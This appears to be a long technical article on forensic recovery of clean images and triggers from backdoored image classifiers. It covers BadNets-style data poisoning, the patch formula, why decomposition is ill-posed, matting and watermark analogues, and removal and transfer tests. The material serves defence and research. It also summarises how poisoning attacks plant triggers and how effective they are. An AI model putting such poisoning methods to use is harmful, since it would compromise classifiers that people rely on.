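# Separating a Trojaned Image into Its Clean Source and Its Trigger

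## The stamped image and the patch formula

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A trojaned classifier, which much of the literature calls a backdoored one, does this well on ordinary pictures but returns a label of an attacker's choosing whenever the picture carries a particular mark, the trigger. The trigger is often a small patch of colour. Someone who has a picture with such a patch may want to separate it into the original photograph, the pixels the attacker laid over it, and a map of where and how strongly the attacker applied them. How fully they can do this depends on what else they have to work with.

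*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern, trained into a network, that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is present in the input. The same trigger works on almost any image, whereas an adversarial example uses a small perturbation computed for one particular image and leaves the network unchanged.

### How a stop sign becomes a speed limit

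The standard illustration, a stop sign with a yellow square on it, goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Their classifier sorted American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, using a dataset of 8,612 labelled images. They planted the trojan by copying some of the training pictures of stop signs, pasting a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, changing the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and adding the altered copies to the training data. This technique is called data poisoning. A network learns by adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels, so this one learns to let the yellow square override everything else about a stop sign. Gu and colleagues later found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign networks that fired only when the trigger was in the picture.

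The finished network classified 90.3% of the stamped stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tested it on clean pictures would have had little reason to reject it. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

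Here "stop sign" is the victim class, the picture's true class, and "speed limit" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to predict.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data can succeed just by adding a few pictures to the training set. After 57 poisoned pictures of people in purple sunglasses were added to around 600,000 training images, a face recognition system identified over 90% of later sunglasses-wearers as the person the attacker had picked.

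### The formula

A colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Most research on stamped triggers describes the stamping like this, at every pixel:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

- x is the source image, the clean picture before anyone touched it.
- t is the trigger pattern, the pixel values that the attacker stamps on. It has the same dimensions as the picture, though its values matter only where the mask is above zero.
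- m is the mask, a number from 0 to 1 at each pixel, which says how much of the source the trigger replaces there.
- x' is the stamped image, the only one of the four that an investigator normally sees.

Suppose a pixel of a red stop sign has the values (200, 30, 40) and the trigger pixel stamped on it is yellow, (250, 220, 0). If the trigger is opaque, m = 1, the source term is zero and the stamped pixel is the trigger's yellow, (250, 220, 0). If m = 0.3, the red value is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 250 = 215, the green value is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 220 = 87, and the blue value is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28. The stamped pixel, (215, 87, 28), is a dark orange that still contains some of the sign's color. Anyone who knows m and t can reverse this calculation to recover the sign's original red, which is called unstamping. This doesn't work for the opaque pixel, because it would require dividing by 1 − m, which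 is zero.

The patch formula took a couple of years to reach this form. Gu and colleagues described stamping in words, as superimposing one image on another. Chen and colleagues gave formulas for three versions. The first blends a whole picture k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the source as α·k + (1 − α)·x, with the same ratio α at every pixel. The second puts an accessory such as a pair of glasses on a face, replacing only the pixels it covers. The third combines the two by blending the glasses with the face at ratio α where they cover it. This third version is the patch formula with m equal to α on the glasses and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues used it to hide the attack by making the glasses nearly invisible in the poisoned training pictures, at α = 0.2. The attacker then wore ordinary opaque glasses.

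*Neural Cleanse* lets each pixel of the mask take any value from 0 to 1. It searches for a trigger by making many small adjustments to a mask and a pattern, and a mask limited to 0 and 1 can't be adjusted in small steps. Wang and colleagues remark that earlier attacks used only zeros and ones, which is true of the yellow square but not of the faint glasses.

Since then the formula has become the usual model of stamping. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) adopted it to cover several attacks at once, and *InverTune* (2025) applied the pairing of mask and pattern to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula to define the BadNets attack.

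The details of the formula vary between papers. *BeniFul* (2024) reverses the mask, writing m·x + (1 − m)·t, so a 1 means an untouched pixel. *Neural Cleanse* uses one mask value for all three colour channels of a pixel, whereas Yu and colleagues allow a separate value for each channel, which triples the number of unknowns in the mask. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) keep the mask binary and write a second formula for triggers that consist of a faint disturbance added to the picture.

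### Opaque, translucent and composite triggers

Kinds of attack differ mainly in their masks. For the yellow square, the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else, so the source is unchanged outside the patch and completely replaced under it. Such patches tend to be small. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, used white squares that covered roughly 1% of the image in its tests.

A translucent trigger has mask values between 0 and 1, often the same value across the whole picture. Examples include the Hello Kitty blend and the reflection attack in *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which uses physical models of glass to make the trigger look like something mirrored in a pane between the camera and the scene. Cheng and colleagues simplify this kind of mixing to a constant mask, so that each pixel becomes, for instance, 0.7 of the source pixel plus 0.3 of the trigger pixel.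 Such a mask changes every pixel but leaves some of the source in each one.

A composite trigger is an ordinary object that makes the network misbehave when it appears together with another object. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes such an attack by Lin and colleagues, in which a picture combining an airplane and an automobile is classified as "bird". Cheng and colleagues fit this attack to the formula with a mask that covers a large region, as when a picture of a truck replaces half of the image. The pixels don't mark the truck as foreign, since the classifier is meant to recognize trucks. The trigger is also more a kind of object than a fixed set of pixel values, so t may differ between stamped images.

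Some triggers do not fit the patch formula. A warp bends the image slightly, so each pixel takes its value from elsewhere in the source, and a colour filter recomputes each pixel from its original colour. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, class the best-known warping attack, WaNet, as neither replacing pixels nor adding to them, and Cheng and colleagues give warps and filters a separate formula. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, argue that methods for finding triggers fail to carry over between attacks because they ignore the space in which the attacker built the trigger.

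### What the investigator is after

"Recovering the original" can mean several things, and a method may manage one of them while failing at the others.

The least demanding goal is to restore the correct label. If an investigator covers the yellow square with a flat red rectangle and the network outputs "stop" again, the label is restored, but the pixels under the square are still missing. The second goal is to restore the picture, which requires the actual source pixels, including the hidden ones. The third is to recover the trigger, which can mean either any pattern that works or only the one the attacker used. Cheng and colleagues point out that pasting a cat onto any image will probably make a classifier output "cat" even without a trojan, so a pattern that works may not be one an attacker stamped. The fourth goal is to find the stamped region, or mask. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses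 in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats finding the trigger and its region as a single aim, but an investigator can outline a patch exactly without knowing what was underneath.

Five measures come up again and again in the experiments. Three of them compare two pictures pixel by pixel or neighbourhood by neighbourhood:

- L1 distance adds up, or averages, the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values. Lower is better.
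- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared difference between the pictures, MSE, and is 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE), in decibels. Higher is better.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures by their average brightness (μ), their contrast (σ) and how far their pixels rise and fall together (σ_ab). For windows a and b it is (2μ_aμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)), where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the picture is the average over all windows, and 1 means identical.

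The other two measures use the classifier's predictions. Accuracy on the restored image is the share of restored pictures that the model assigns to their true class. The attack success rate (ASR) of a recovered trigger is the share of images that the model assigns to the target class after the investigator stamps the trigger on them. Cheng and colleagues compute ASR on test images not used in the search for the trigger, which is the right precaution because the search can produce a pattern that works only on the images it used.

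| Goal | Measure | What the investigator compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct label | Accuracy on the restored image | The model's answer and the true class |
| Source picture | L1, PSNR, SSIM | The restored picture and the original |
| A trigger that works | ASR | The model's answers and the target class |
| The trigger actually stamped | L1, PSNR, SSIM | Clean images carrying the recovered trigger and the same images carrying the true one |
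| Stamped region | None of the five directly | The last comparison penalises a misplaced trigger; overlap between the true and recovered masks would test the region itself |

The three picture measures require the true original or the true trigger, which are available in experiments but almost never in real investigations. It is also easy to score well on them when the patch is small. Suppose a patch covers 1% of a picture and differs by 100 levels from what lies beneath it. Returning the stamped image unchanged gives a mean squared difference of 100 and a PSNR of about 28 decibels, the same scores as a restoration that is off by 10 levels everywhere. A good score for the whole picture is therefore weak evidence that the patch was removed, so the experiment also needs to report scores for the patch region alone.

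The picture measures can also rank two recovered triggers in the wrong order. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, Februus, an older method that cuts out the suspect area and redraws it, recovered only part of a patch, while their own method recovered nearly all of it along with some noise too faint to see. Februus still scored better on the picture measures.

The L1 distance is different from the L1 norm of a mask, which *Neural Cleanse* uses to measure the size of a trigger. The norm is the sum of the mask's values, so an opaque patch of 24 by 24 pixels has an L1 norm of 576.

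### What the investigator holds

Some investigators have only the model. Yu and colleagues use the weights of the network's last layer, without any pictures, to detect whether the model is trojaned and which class is the target. They do not try to produce the trigger. Having the weights also lets an investigator compute gradients, which measure how the model's answer would shift if each pixel changed a little, and most searches for triggers use them. An investigator may instead have only the model's answers, as with a paid online service. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the investigator can submit pictures and receive a probability for each class.

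Besides the model, the investigator usually has some clean images. *Neural Cleanse* needs the model and a set of correctly labelled images, and Xiang and colleagues likewise use a small clean set but no images containing the trigger. Without a stamped image to separate, the investigator can only use the model to work out what sort of trigger it would respond to.

A single stamped image changes the task to finding a particular source and a particular patch. The investigator may or may not also have the model that the image was meant to fool. Several stamped images that share a trigger help more, because the trigger repeats while the photographs behind it vary. Cheng and colleagues imagine users who notice a few strange misclassifications, save the pictures and send them to an analyst. Their analyst is well supplied, with the model, ten stamped images, 100 clean ones and a generative network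 trained on ordinary pictures that can tell plausible images from implausible ones.

That analyst also knows the victim and target labels. The target label is often easy to find, because the model outputs it for stamped images. Finding the victim label requires a person who can look past the patch and identify what the picture shows. If both labels are unknown and the attack may turn any class into any other, a classifier for the 43 traffic signs of a common German benchmark has 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible victim-target pairs.

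## Why the pixels alone do not fix source, mask and trigger

An investigator who has one stamped image, but no model, no original and no other picture carrying the trigger, can use only the patch formula, which has many solutions. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Splitting a single stamped image is always ill-posed because the solution is never unique. Where the mask is close to 1, the solution is also, in practice, too sensitive to small changes in the data.

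### Three equations for seven unknowns

Each pixel of a colour picture has seven unknowns: three colour values for the source, three for the trigger and one value for the mask. The investigator knows the three colour values of the stamped image, and the patch formula gives one equation for each, so there are four fewer equations than unknowns. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 equations and 351,232 unknowns.

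A single grey pixel, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, is enough to show the trouble. Suppose the source is 0.30, the trigger is 0.80 and the mask is 0.5. The stamped pixel is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55. Someone who sees only the 0.55 can explain it in infinitely many ways, including these:

| Mask m | Source x | Trigger t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
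| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.55 | anything |
| 1 | anything | 0.55 |

The last two rows are the trivial answers. If m is 0 everywhere, nothing was stamped and the source is the stamped image itself. If m is 1 everywhere, the attacker replaced every pixel, so the stamped image is the trigger and the source could be any picture. Both answers reproduce the stamped image perfectly, so a method that scores a decomposition only by recombining the parts and comparing the result with the stamped image will give both a perfect score. Preferring the smallest mask doesn't help, because that selects the empty mask.

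In *Blind Visual Motif Removal from a Single Image*, Hertz, Fogel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to remove text and drawings from photographs, and scored its reconstruction of the background only inside the overlay. When they used the network's own estimate of where the overlay was, training tended to end with an empty mask, presumably because an empty mask leaves no area in which to make mistakes. They therefore scored inside the true mask, which they had because they had made the training pictures themselves.

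The limits on brightness rule out some combinations. If the mask at the grey pixel is 0.1, the source must lie between 0.50 and 0.61, whatever the trigger is. If the mask is 0.5, the source can be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.00. So an investigator who knows that a trigger is faint also knows the source fairly well, but a single pixel is not enough to determine how faint the trigger is.

Any further knowledge changes the count. For a colour pixel with a mask strictly between 0 and 1, it goes as follows:

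| What the investigator has | Equations | Unknowns | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One stamped image | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| One stamped image and its mask | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| One stamped image and its original | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| One stamped image, its mask and its trigger | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| K stamped images with the same trigger and mask | 3K | 3K + 4 | 4 |
| Two stamped images and both originals | 6 | 4 | none, with 2 equations to spare |

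### Opaque patches

An opaque patch leaves the trigger's pixels visible, but the source pixels beneath it cannbe calculated from the stamped values, because those values do not depend on them. Hertz and colleagues therefore treat the removal of a fully opaque overlay as inpainting, which fills a missing region with plausible content inferred from its surroundings. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, use a very similar equation to remove the marks that lens dirt and fences leave on photographs. Where the dirt or fence blocks all the light, the camera records nothing of the scene, so they too must rely on neighbouring pixels.

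The investigator still has to find out which pixels the attacker replaced, and the patch formula doesn't determine this either. Any set of pixels could be the patch. The formula fits the stamped image exactly as long as the trigger matches the image inside the patch and the source matches it everywhere else, whatever values the source has under the patch. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 2^1,024 possible sets of pixels, a number with 309 digits.

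Assuming that the trigger is a square leaves only 11,440 candidates in the same picture, few enough for a computer to try one by one. But the investigator still needs a reason to prefer one square to another. A person picks out the yellow square on the stop sign at once because they have seen other stop signs and know that they don't have yellow squares on them.

### Translucent masks and the growth of errors

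Unstamping works for translucent triggers, and networks trained to remove watermarks can use the same division. *WDNet* (Liu, Zhu and Bai, 2020), for example, applies it to a mask and a watermark that its network has estimated.

The trouble is that unstamping magnifies errors. Leaving signs aside:

- an error of e in the stamped value becomes e/(1 − m) in the source;
- an error of e in the trigger becomes m·e/(1 − m);
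- a small error of e in the mask becomes about e·(x − t)/(1 − m).

All three contain the factor 1/(1 − m), which is 1.25 at a mask of 0.2, 2 at 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Image files usually store whole numbers, so rounding alone can change a stamped value by half a level. Unstamping turns that error into 1 level at a mask of 0.5, 5 levels at 0.9 and 50 levels at 0.99. At 0.99 the trigger is still technically translucent, but stamping reduces the 256 possible levels of the source to about three, and most of the detail is permanently lost.

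Errors in the mask are often worse. Suppose the source pixel is 200, the trigger pixel is 50 and the mask is 0.9, so the stamped pixel is 65. An investigator who knows the trigger exactly but believes the mask is 0.88 calculates a source of (65 − 44)/0.12 = 175. If they believe it is 0.92, they get 237.5. When the true mask is 0.2, underestimating it by the same 0.02 gives 196 instead of 200, which few people would notice.

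Early in their joint search for source and trigger, Cheng and colleagues got dark, noisy sources from poor guesses at the mask, until they added a step that rescales the brightness.

Removing even a faint overlay requires a precise estimate of it. Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017) found in *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks* that an error of two levels in an estimated watermark can leave visible traces in the restored photograph. The watermarks they took from stock-photo websites had estimated opacities between 0.17 and 0.45, so the factor 1/(1 − m) was below 2 in every case. The traces are easiest to see where the photograph underneath is smooth.

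### The same equation in image matting

This equation also describes matting, a problem that photo editors and film studios worked on long before anyone trojaned a classifier. Matting means cutting a foreground object out of a picture, including the half-transparent pixels around hair or smoke, so that it can be placed on a new background. The foreground corresponds to the trigger, the background to the source, and the opacity map, called the alpha matte, to the mask.

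Levin, Lischinski and Weiss, in *A Closed-Form Solution to Natural Image Matting*, begin from the same count of three equations and seven unknowns. They make up the difference with an assumption and some help from the user. In the simplest version, for grey pictures, they assume that the foreground brightness F and the background brightness B hardly change within a small window, typically 3 by 3 pixels. If the picture's brightness at a pixel is I, the formula then rearranges to

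m = (I − B)/(F − B)

F and B are assumed to be the same across the window, so the mask there is a stretched and shifted copy of the picture. A window of nine pixels now has nine equations and eleven unknowns (nine mask values, F and B), which leaves the stretch and the shift undetermined. The windows overlap, which ties the stretch and shift of each one to those of its neighbours. Levin and colleagues measure how far a proposed mask departs from a stretched and shifted copy of the picture in each window, add up the results, and find the mask with the lowest total by solving one large system of linear equations. For colour pictures, they can let F and B vary within a window, as long as the foreground colours lie on a straight line in colour space and the background colours do too.

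A mask that is constant over the whole picture has a total of zero, the lowest possible, so the user has to rule out such trivial answers by scribbling on a few pixels that are certainly foreground and a few that are certainly background. In an artificial test with computer-generated smoke over coloured bands, the method recovered the true mask exactly, but only after the user had put a scribble inside every connected region. Levin and colleagues prove that if their assumption holds and the scribbles are correct, the true mask is one of the best-scoring answers. They don't prove that it is the only one, and with too few scribbles other masks score equally well.

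An investigator could use all of this on a patch they can see. A plain yellow square on a plain red sign fits the assumption well, and a person can easily scribble inside and outside it. A trigger of randomly coloured pixels doesn't fit the assumption.

For translucent triggers, even the exact mask does not determine the source and trigger colours, because each pixel gives three equations for six unknowns. Germer, Uelwer and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Multi-Level Foreground Estimation*, estimate foreground colours from a known mask. They have to add a term that favours smooth colours, because otherwise the foreground could be anything where the mask is 0 and the background could be anything where it is 1.

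To measure how much this matters, Dekel and colleagues stamped translucent watermarks on 1,000 photographs. They then gave a single-image matting method by Levin and colleagues the true mask and used it to recover the photographs. The results scored 15.7 decibels for one watermark and 21.4 for the other. A score of 15.7 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 42 levels out of 255. The method did worst with coloured watermarks, where it couldn't separate the watermark's colours from the photograph's. The test is somewhat unfair to a matting tool, since people who cut out a foreground seldom need the background, but an investigator mainly needs the background because it is the source picture.

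### When the original is available

An investigator may be able to find the clean original of a stamped picture. The stop-sign attackers, for example, stamped copies of training pictures, so anyone holding that training set could look for the original of each one. Even with the source known, the trigger and mask leave four unknowns at each colour pixel, and there are only three equations.

A film studio that shoots an actor in front of a blue screen is in the same position. It knows the backing colour and wants the actor's colours and opacity, but it is still one equation short. At the grey pixel, if the source is known to be 0.30 and the stamped value is 0.55, the mask could be 0.5 with a trigger of 0.80, 1 with a trigger of 0.55, or any value in between with a matching trigger. Very faint masks are ruled out, because even a pure white trigger would need a mask of at least 0.36 to lift 0.30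 to 0.55.

One more fact about the trigger can be enough to determine the mask and the trigger's colour. In the earlier example, a red sign pixel of (200, 30, 40) under a yellow trigger became (215, 87, 28). If the investigator knows that the trigger contains no blue, all the blue in the stamped pixel must come from the sign. So 28 = (1 − m) × 40, the mask is 0.3, and the trigger's red and green follow as 250 and 220. Blue-screen work depends on similar restrictions, such as requiring that the colours of an actor or a model spaceship contain little blue or be close to grey.

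A second known original removes the need for such luck, provided both pictures carry the same trigger and mask. Take a second picture whose source value at the grey pixel is 0.70. The stamped value is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.75. Subtracting one patch formula from the other makes the trigger cancel:

x'₂ − x'₁ = (1 − m)·(x₂ − x₁)

Substituting the numbers gives 0.75 − 0.55 = (1 − m) × (0.70 − 0.30), so 1 − m = 0.20/0.40 and the mask m is exactly 0.5. Then m·t = 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40, so the trigger t is exactly 0.80. The equivalent in film work is to photograph a motionless object in front of two backgrounds, which can be any two pictures that differ at every pixel.

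In colour, the two pictures give six equations for four unknowns, which leaves two equations as a check. If the second source pixel in the yellow example is (100, 100, 100), the stamped pixel is (145, 136, 70). The stamped red, green and blue values differ between the two pictures by 70, 49 and 42 levels, and the source values differ by 100, 70 and 60, so the ratio is 0.7 in all three channels. If the ratios disagreed by more than rounding can explain, the investigator would know that either the attacker had not used the patch formula with a single mask value or the trigger had changed between pictures.

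The method fails where the two originals have the same value, because both differences are then zero, and it is unreliable where they are close. Rounding can change the difference between two stamped values by up to one level, which shifts the estimated mask by up to 0.01 if the originals differ by 100 levels and by up to 0.2 if they differ by 5. With more than two pairs, the investigator can fit a line at each pixel to the stamped values plotted against the source values. The slope is 1 − m and the intercept is m·t.

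### Several stamped images without their originals

More often the investigator has several stamped images and none of the originals. If all of them carry the same trigger and mask in the same place, each new image adds three equations per pixel and three unknowns, the colours of its own source, so there are still four more unknowns than equations. In the grey example, the stamped values 0.55 and 0.75 came from sources of 0.30 and 0.70 under a mask of 0.5. They also fit sources of 0.40 and 0.67 under a mask of 0.25 and a white trigger, or sources of 0.55 and 0.75 with no stamping.

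These answers differ in contrast. Stamping pulls all the photographs towards the trigger, so a stronger mask implies that the originals were further apart. Choosing a mask therefore means deciding how much the photographs varied at that pixel before the attacker altered them, and the investigator knows something about that variation.

At the very least, the photographs can't have varied by more than the full range from black to white. The spread of the stamped values is 1 − m times the spread of the sources, which is at most 1, so

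1 − m ≥ largest stamped value − smallest stamped value

If the values of ten stamped images range from 0.45 to 0.85 at some pixel, the mask there is at most 0.6. If the mask is 0.5, the trigger must lie between 0.70 and 0.90, since otherwise some source would be darker than black or brighter than white. But the images set no lower limit on the mask, because a mask of zero is consistent with any number of them.

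The bound becomes an equality when the scene is known to range from black to white at every pixel. In their work on dirty lenses, Gu and colleagues arranged this by projecting a checkerboard onto a scene and shifting it a little between pictures, so that each point was fully lit in some pictures and dark in others. At each pixel, the brightest value minus the darkest is the share of light that the dirt lets through, and the darkest value is the light the dirt itself adds. As a check, they compared the sum of the brightest and darkest values with a photograph of the fully lit scene, and the two agreed to within 0.6% on average. An investigator of trojaned images can't choose the photographs, but in a large enough collection most pixels will be nearly black in some picture and nearly white in another.

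A simpler approach assumes that the stamped photographs were originally of the same sort as some clean ones the investigator has. Before stamping, the brightness at a given pixel should then have had the same mean and standard deviation in both sets. Stamping multiplies the standard deviation by 1 − m, where m is the mask. If the standard deviation is 0.25 in the clean images and 0.20 in the stamped ones, then 1 − m = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, so m = 0.2. The means then give the trigger, t. If the clean mean is 0.48 and the stamped mean is 0.50, then 0.50 = 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × t, so t = 0.58.

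Engineers have used this idea to correct infrared cameras, in which each sensor element has its own gain, corresponding to 1 − m, and its own offset, corresponding to m·t. In *Nonuniformity Correction Of Infrared Image Sequences Using The Constant-statistics Constraint*, Harris and Chiang (1999) developed a version that reduces ghosting, which they say affects every method that calibrates a camera from ordinary scenes. Ghosts appear when something stays in one place for too long and the correction treats it as a property of the sensor. Anything that sits in the same place in all the stamped photographs would mislead an investigator in the same way.

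With few images, the estimates of the mask and trigger are poor. If the values follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from n of them has a relative error of roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 24% for ten images. The estimate of 0.8 for 1 − m could easily be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.99, so the mask could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.39. The mean of ten stamped values has an error of about 0.06. Dividing by a mask of 0.2 makes the error in the trigger 0.3, more than a quarter of the whole range, even if the mask is known perfectly. Getting the standard deviation right to 1% takes about 5,000 images.

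If the attacker blended the trigger into the whole picture at a constant ratio, the investigator can average the mask estimate over all the pixels. This improves the estimate considerably, though less than it would if neighbouring pixels varied independently. Averaging over pixels does not improve the trigger estimate, because the trigger has a different value at each pixel.

The clean images also have to come from the same classes as the stamped images, which often come from a single victim class. For example, pixel values at the centre of the picture might have a standard deviation of 0.15 among stop signs and 0.25 among traffic signs in general. An investigator who compares stamped stop signs with clean signs of every kind would then find a ratio of 0.6 and infer a mask of 0.4 at the centre, even if the centre was not stamped.

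An opaque patch in a fixed position is an exception. At each pixel it covers, all ten stamped images have exactly the same value. Ten different photographs would hardly ever match like this by chance, except in places like a black border or an overexposed sky. Ten images are therefore enough to read off the mask and the trigger almost directly, but they don't help recover the source pixels under the patch.

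### Recovering a watermark from many photographs

When many photographs carry the same visible watermark, assumptions about photographs can help separate the watermark from the images beneath it. Stock-photo websites put the same translucent logo on millions of preview pictures. Dekel and colleagues collected between 285 and 3,000 previews from each of four such sites and recovered both the logo and the photographs beneath it without any clean originals.

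Their method starts with gradients, the changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. At each position, they take the median gradient across the whole collection. Photographs have few strong edges, and those edges rarely fall on the same pixel in many pictures, so the median mostly removes the photographs and keeps the watermark. The result is close to the gradient of m·t, apart from an offset along the edges of the mask, and they use it to rebuild a rough image of m·t. If the watermark's position varies between pictures, they use this image to find it in each one, then repeat the estimation and the search two or three times.

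The mask m and the trigger t must still be separated. To estimate the mask's shape, the watermark-removal procedure runs the matting method of Levin and colleagues on every picture, using the rough watermark to place the scribbles automatically, and takes the median of the results. To estimate the mask's strength, it uses patches where the photograph is almost black. The source there is close to zero, so the stamped value is approximately m·t.

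The grey pixel has a mask of 0.5 and a trigger of 0.80. If the photographs have an average brightness of 0.48, the average stamped value is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.64, while the value over black is 0.40. The difference, 0.24, must equal (1 − m) × 0.48, so the mask m is 0.5. The black patches serve as known originals, and every collection that Dekel and colleagues tested contained thousands of them.

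A final search then uses 50 of the pictures to adjust the watermark, the mask and the photographs together. It looks for a combination that reproduces the stamped pictures, is smooth around the edges of the mask, and keeps m·t close to the gradients found at the start. Dekel and colleagues note that without this last condition the answer is ambiguous, even with many pictures and the smoothness conditions.

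The new method scored 36.2 and 32.7 decibels on the test photographs for which single-image matting had scored 15.7 and 21.4. A score of 36.2 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 4 levels. Unstamping with the rough first estimate alone gave just under 31 decibels for both watermarks. Once the watermark and mask are known, removing the watermark from a new picture takes seconds or at most about a minute. Dekel and colleagues still solve for the new photograph with the smoothness conditions, because small errors would show if they divided directly.

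They also tried to defeat their own method. Placing the watermark at random positions made almost no difference to the scores. For the watermark that had scored 36.2, varying the opacity by up to 20 levels out of 255 brought the score down to 33.2, and bending the watermark by up to one pixel, differently in each picture, brought it down to 31.2. They could still estimate the bent watermark, since the bending averages out over many pictures, but they couldn't line up the estimate precisely enough with each bent copy.

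A translucent trigger in the corner of a photograph is much like a watermark. Dekel and colleagues found a few hundred images sufficient, so an investigator with that many stamped images could hope for similar results. With only ten, the investigator couldn't expect the photographs to cancel as cleanly, and would need luck to find enough black patches in the right places.

Stock photographs vary in subject, but the stamped images from an attack on stop signs all show stop signs, often centred and about the same size. The sign's edges would then line up across the collection as reliably as the trigger's, and the median would keep both. Clean pictures of stop signs, framed the same way, would show which edges belong to the sign.

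## What the classifier's answers add

An investigator who also has the trojaned model can check a proposed decomposition by running pictures through the model. If the decomposition of the stamped stop sign is right, the model should classify the recovered source as something other than "speed limit", ideally as "stop". It should also classify other clean pictures as "speed limit" once the investigator stamps the recovered trigger on them.

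### The removal test and the transfer test

To check the source, the investigator uses the removal test, erasing or redrawing a suspected region and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The transfer test checks the trigger. For this, the investigator copies the region's pixels onto clean pictures of other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to the target class. *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes NEO, a detection system that runs the removal test first and then the transfer test.

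The empty mask, one of the two trivial answers, fails both tests. The model still labels the unchanged image "speed limit", and pasting nothing onto a clean picture changes no labels.

The full mask is harder to rule out because it passes both tests. It passes the removal test because it allows any source, including a clean stop sign. It passes the transfer test because pasting the whole stamped image over a clean picture reproduces the stamped image, which the model labels "speed limit".

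A large pasted region causes errors merely by hiding the object underneath. To control for this, *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) pastes each suspected region twice, once with its own pixels and once filled with something meaningless, such as random noise. A real trigger should cause errors only with its own pixels, so the control excludes a region as large as the picture, which causes errors either way.

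With this control, Chou and colleagues correctly flagged 96.22% of attacked pictures and cleared 95.36% of clean ones, averaged over three kinds of attack. But a picture can be flagged correctly even if the trigger's outline is wrong. In one of their face recognition examples, the region they first extracted covered the face as well as the trigger, and they needed a further step to trim it.

### Regions that pass both tests

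Suppose the attacker stamped an opaque 8-by-8-pixel patch on the image, and the model responds whenever at least 40 of the 64 pixels are in place. The 40-pixel threshold is invented, but the tolerance is realistic. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) call an altered trigger that still works a fuzzy trigger, and attribute the tolerance to attackers preferring strong patterns that models learn easily.

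A strip containing 40 of the patch's 64 pixels passes the transfer test, because 40 are enough, and the removal test, because the remaining 24 are not. A rectangle that contains the whole patch and some of the surrounding photograph also passes both tests. If the patch sits in the corner of a 32 by 32 picture, 6,755 rectangles contain at least 40 of its pixels. The noise control would discard the largest, but many would remain, and only one of them is the true patch. Choosing the smallest would give the investigator only part of the patch.

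The main object of a picture can also be mistaken for a trigger. In a clean photograph of a speed-limit sign, erasing the sign changes the classifier's answer, and pasting the sign over other pictures makes the classifier label many of them "speed limit". The noise control detects this only if the sign is large enough to hide what is beneath it. In a stamped image of a stop sign, the answer may depend on the sign as well as the patch, because some attackers train a trigger to work on only one victim class. Erasing the sign then changes the answer even though the patch is still there.

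The transfer test can also reject the correct region. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a trigger can fail when its position or appearance differs from that used in training, so the investigator should paste the region at the same position where they found it. The attack in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) gives every image its own trigger, which does not work on other images.

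Patterns that look nothing like the trigger can also make the classifier output the target class. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) subtracted a network's average internal features on clean pictures from its average on triggered ones to get a "backdoor direction". They then made small changes to clean pictures that moved the features in this direction and the label towards the target class. These changes succeeded more than 90% of the time, even after defences had made the original trigger useless. Each change was computed for a single picture, so an investigator could not find one patch and paste it onto others. An ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target class did about as well, so an investigator can't tell from the label alone whether a pattern exploited the backdoor or some other weakness.

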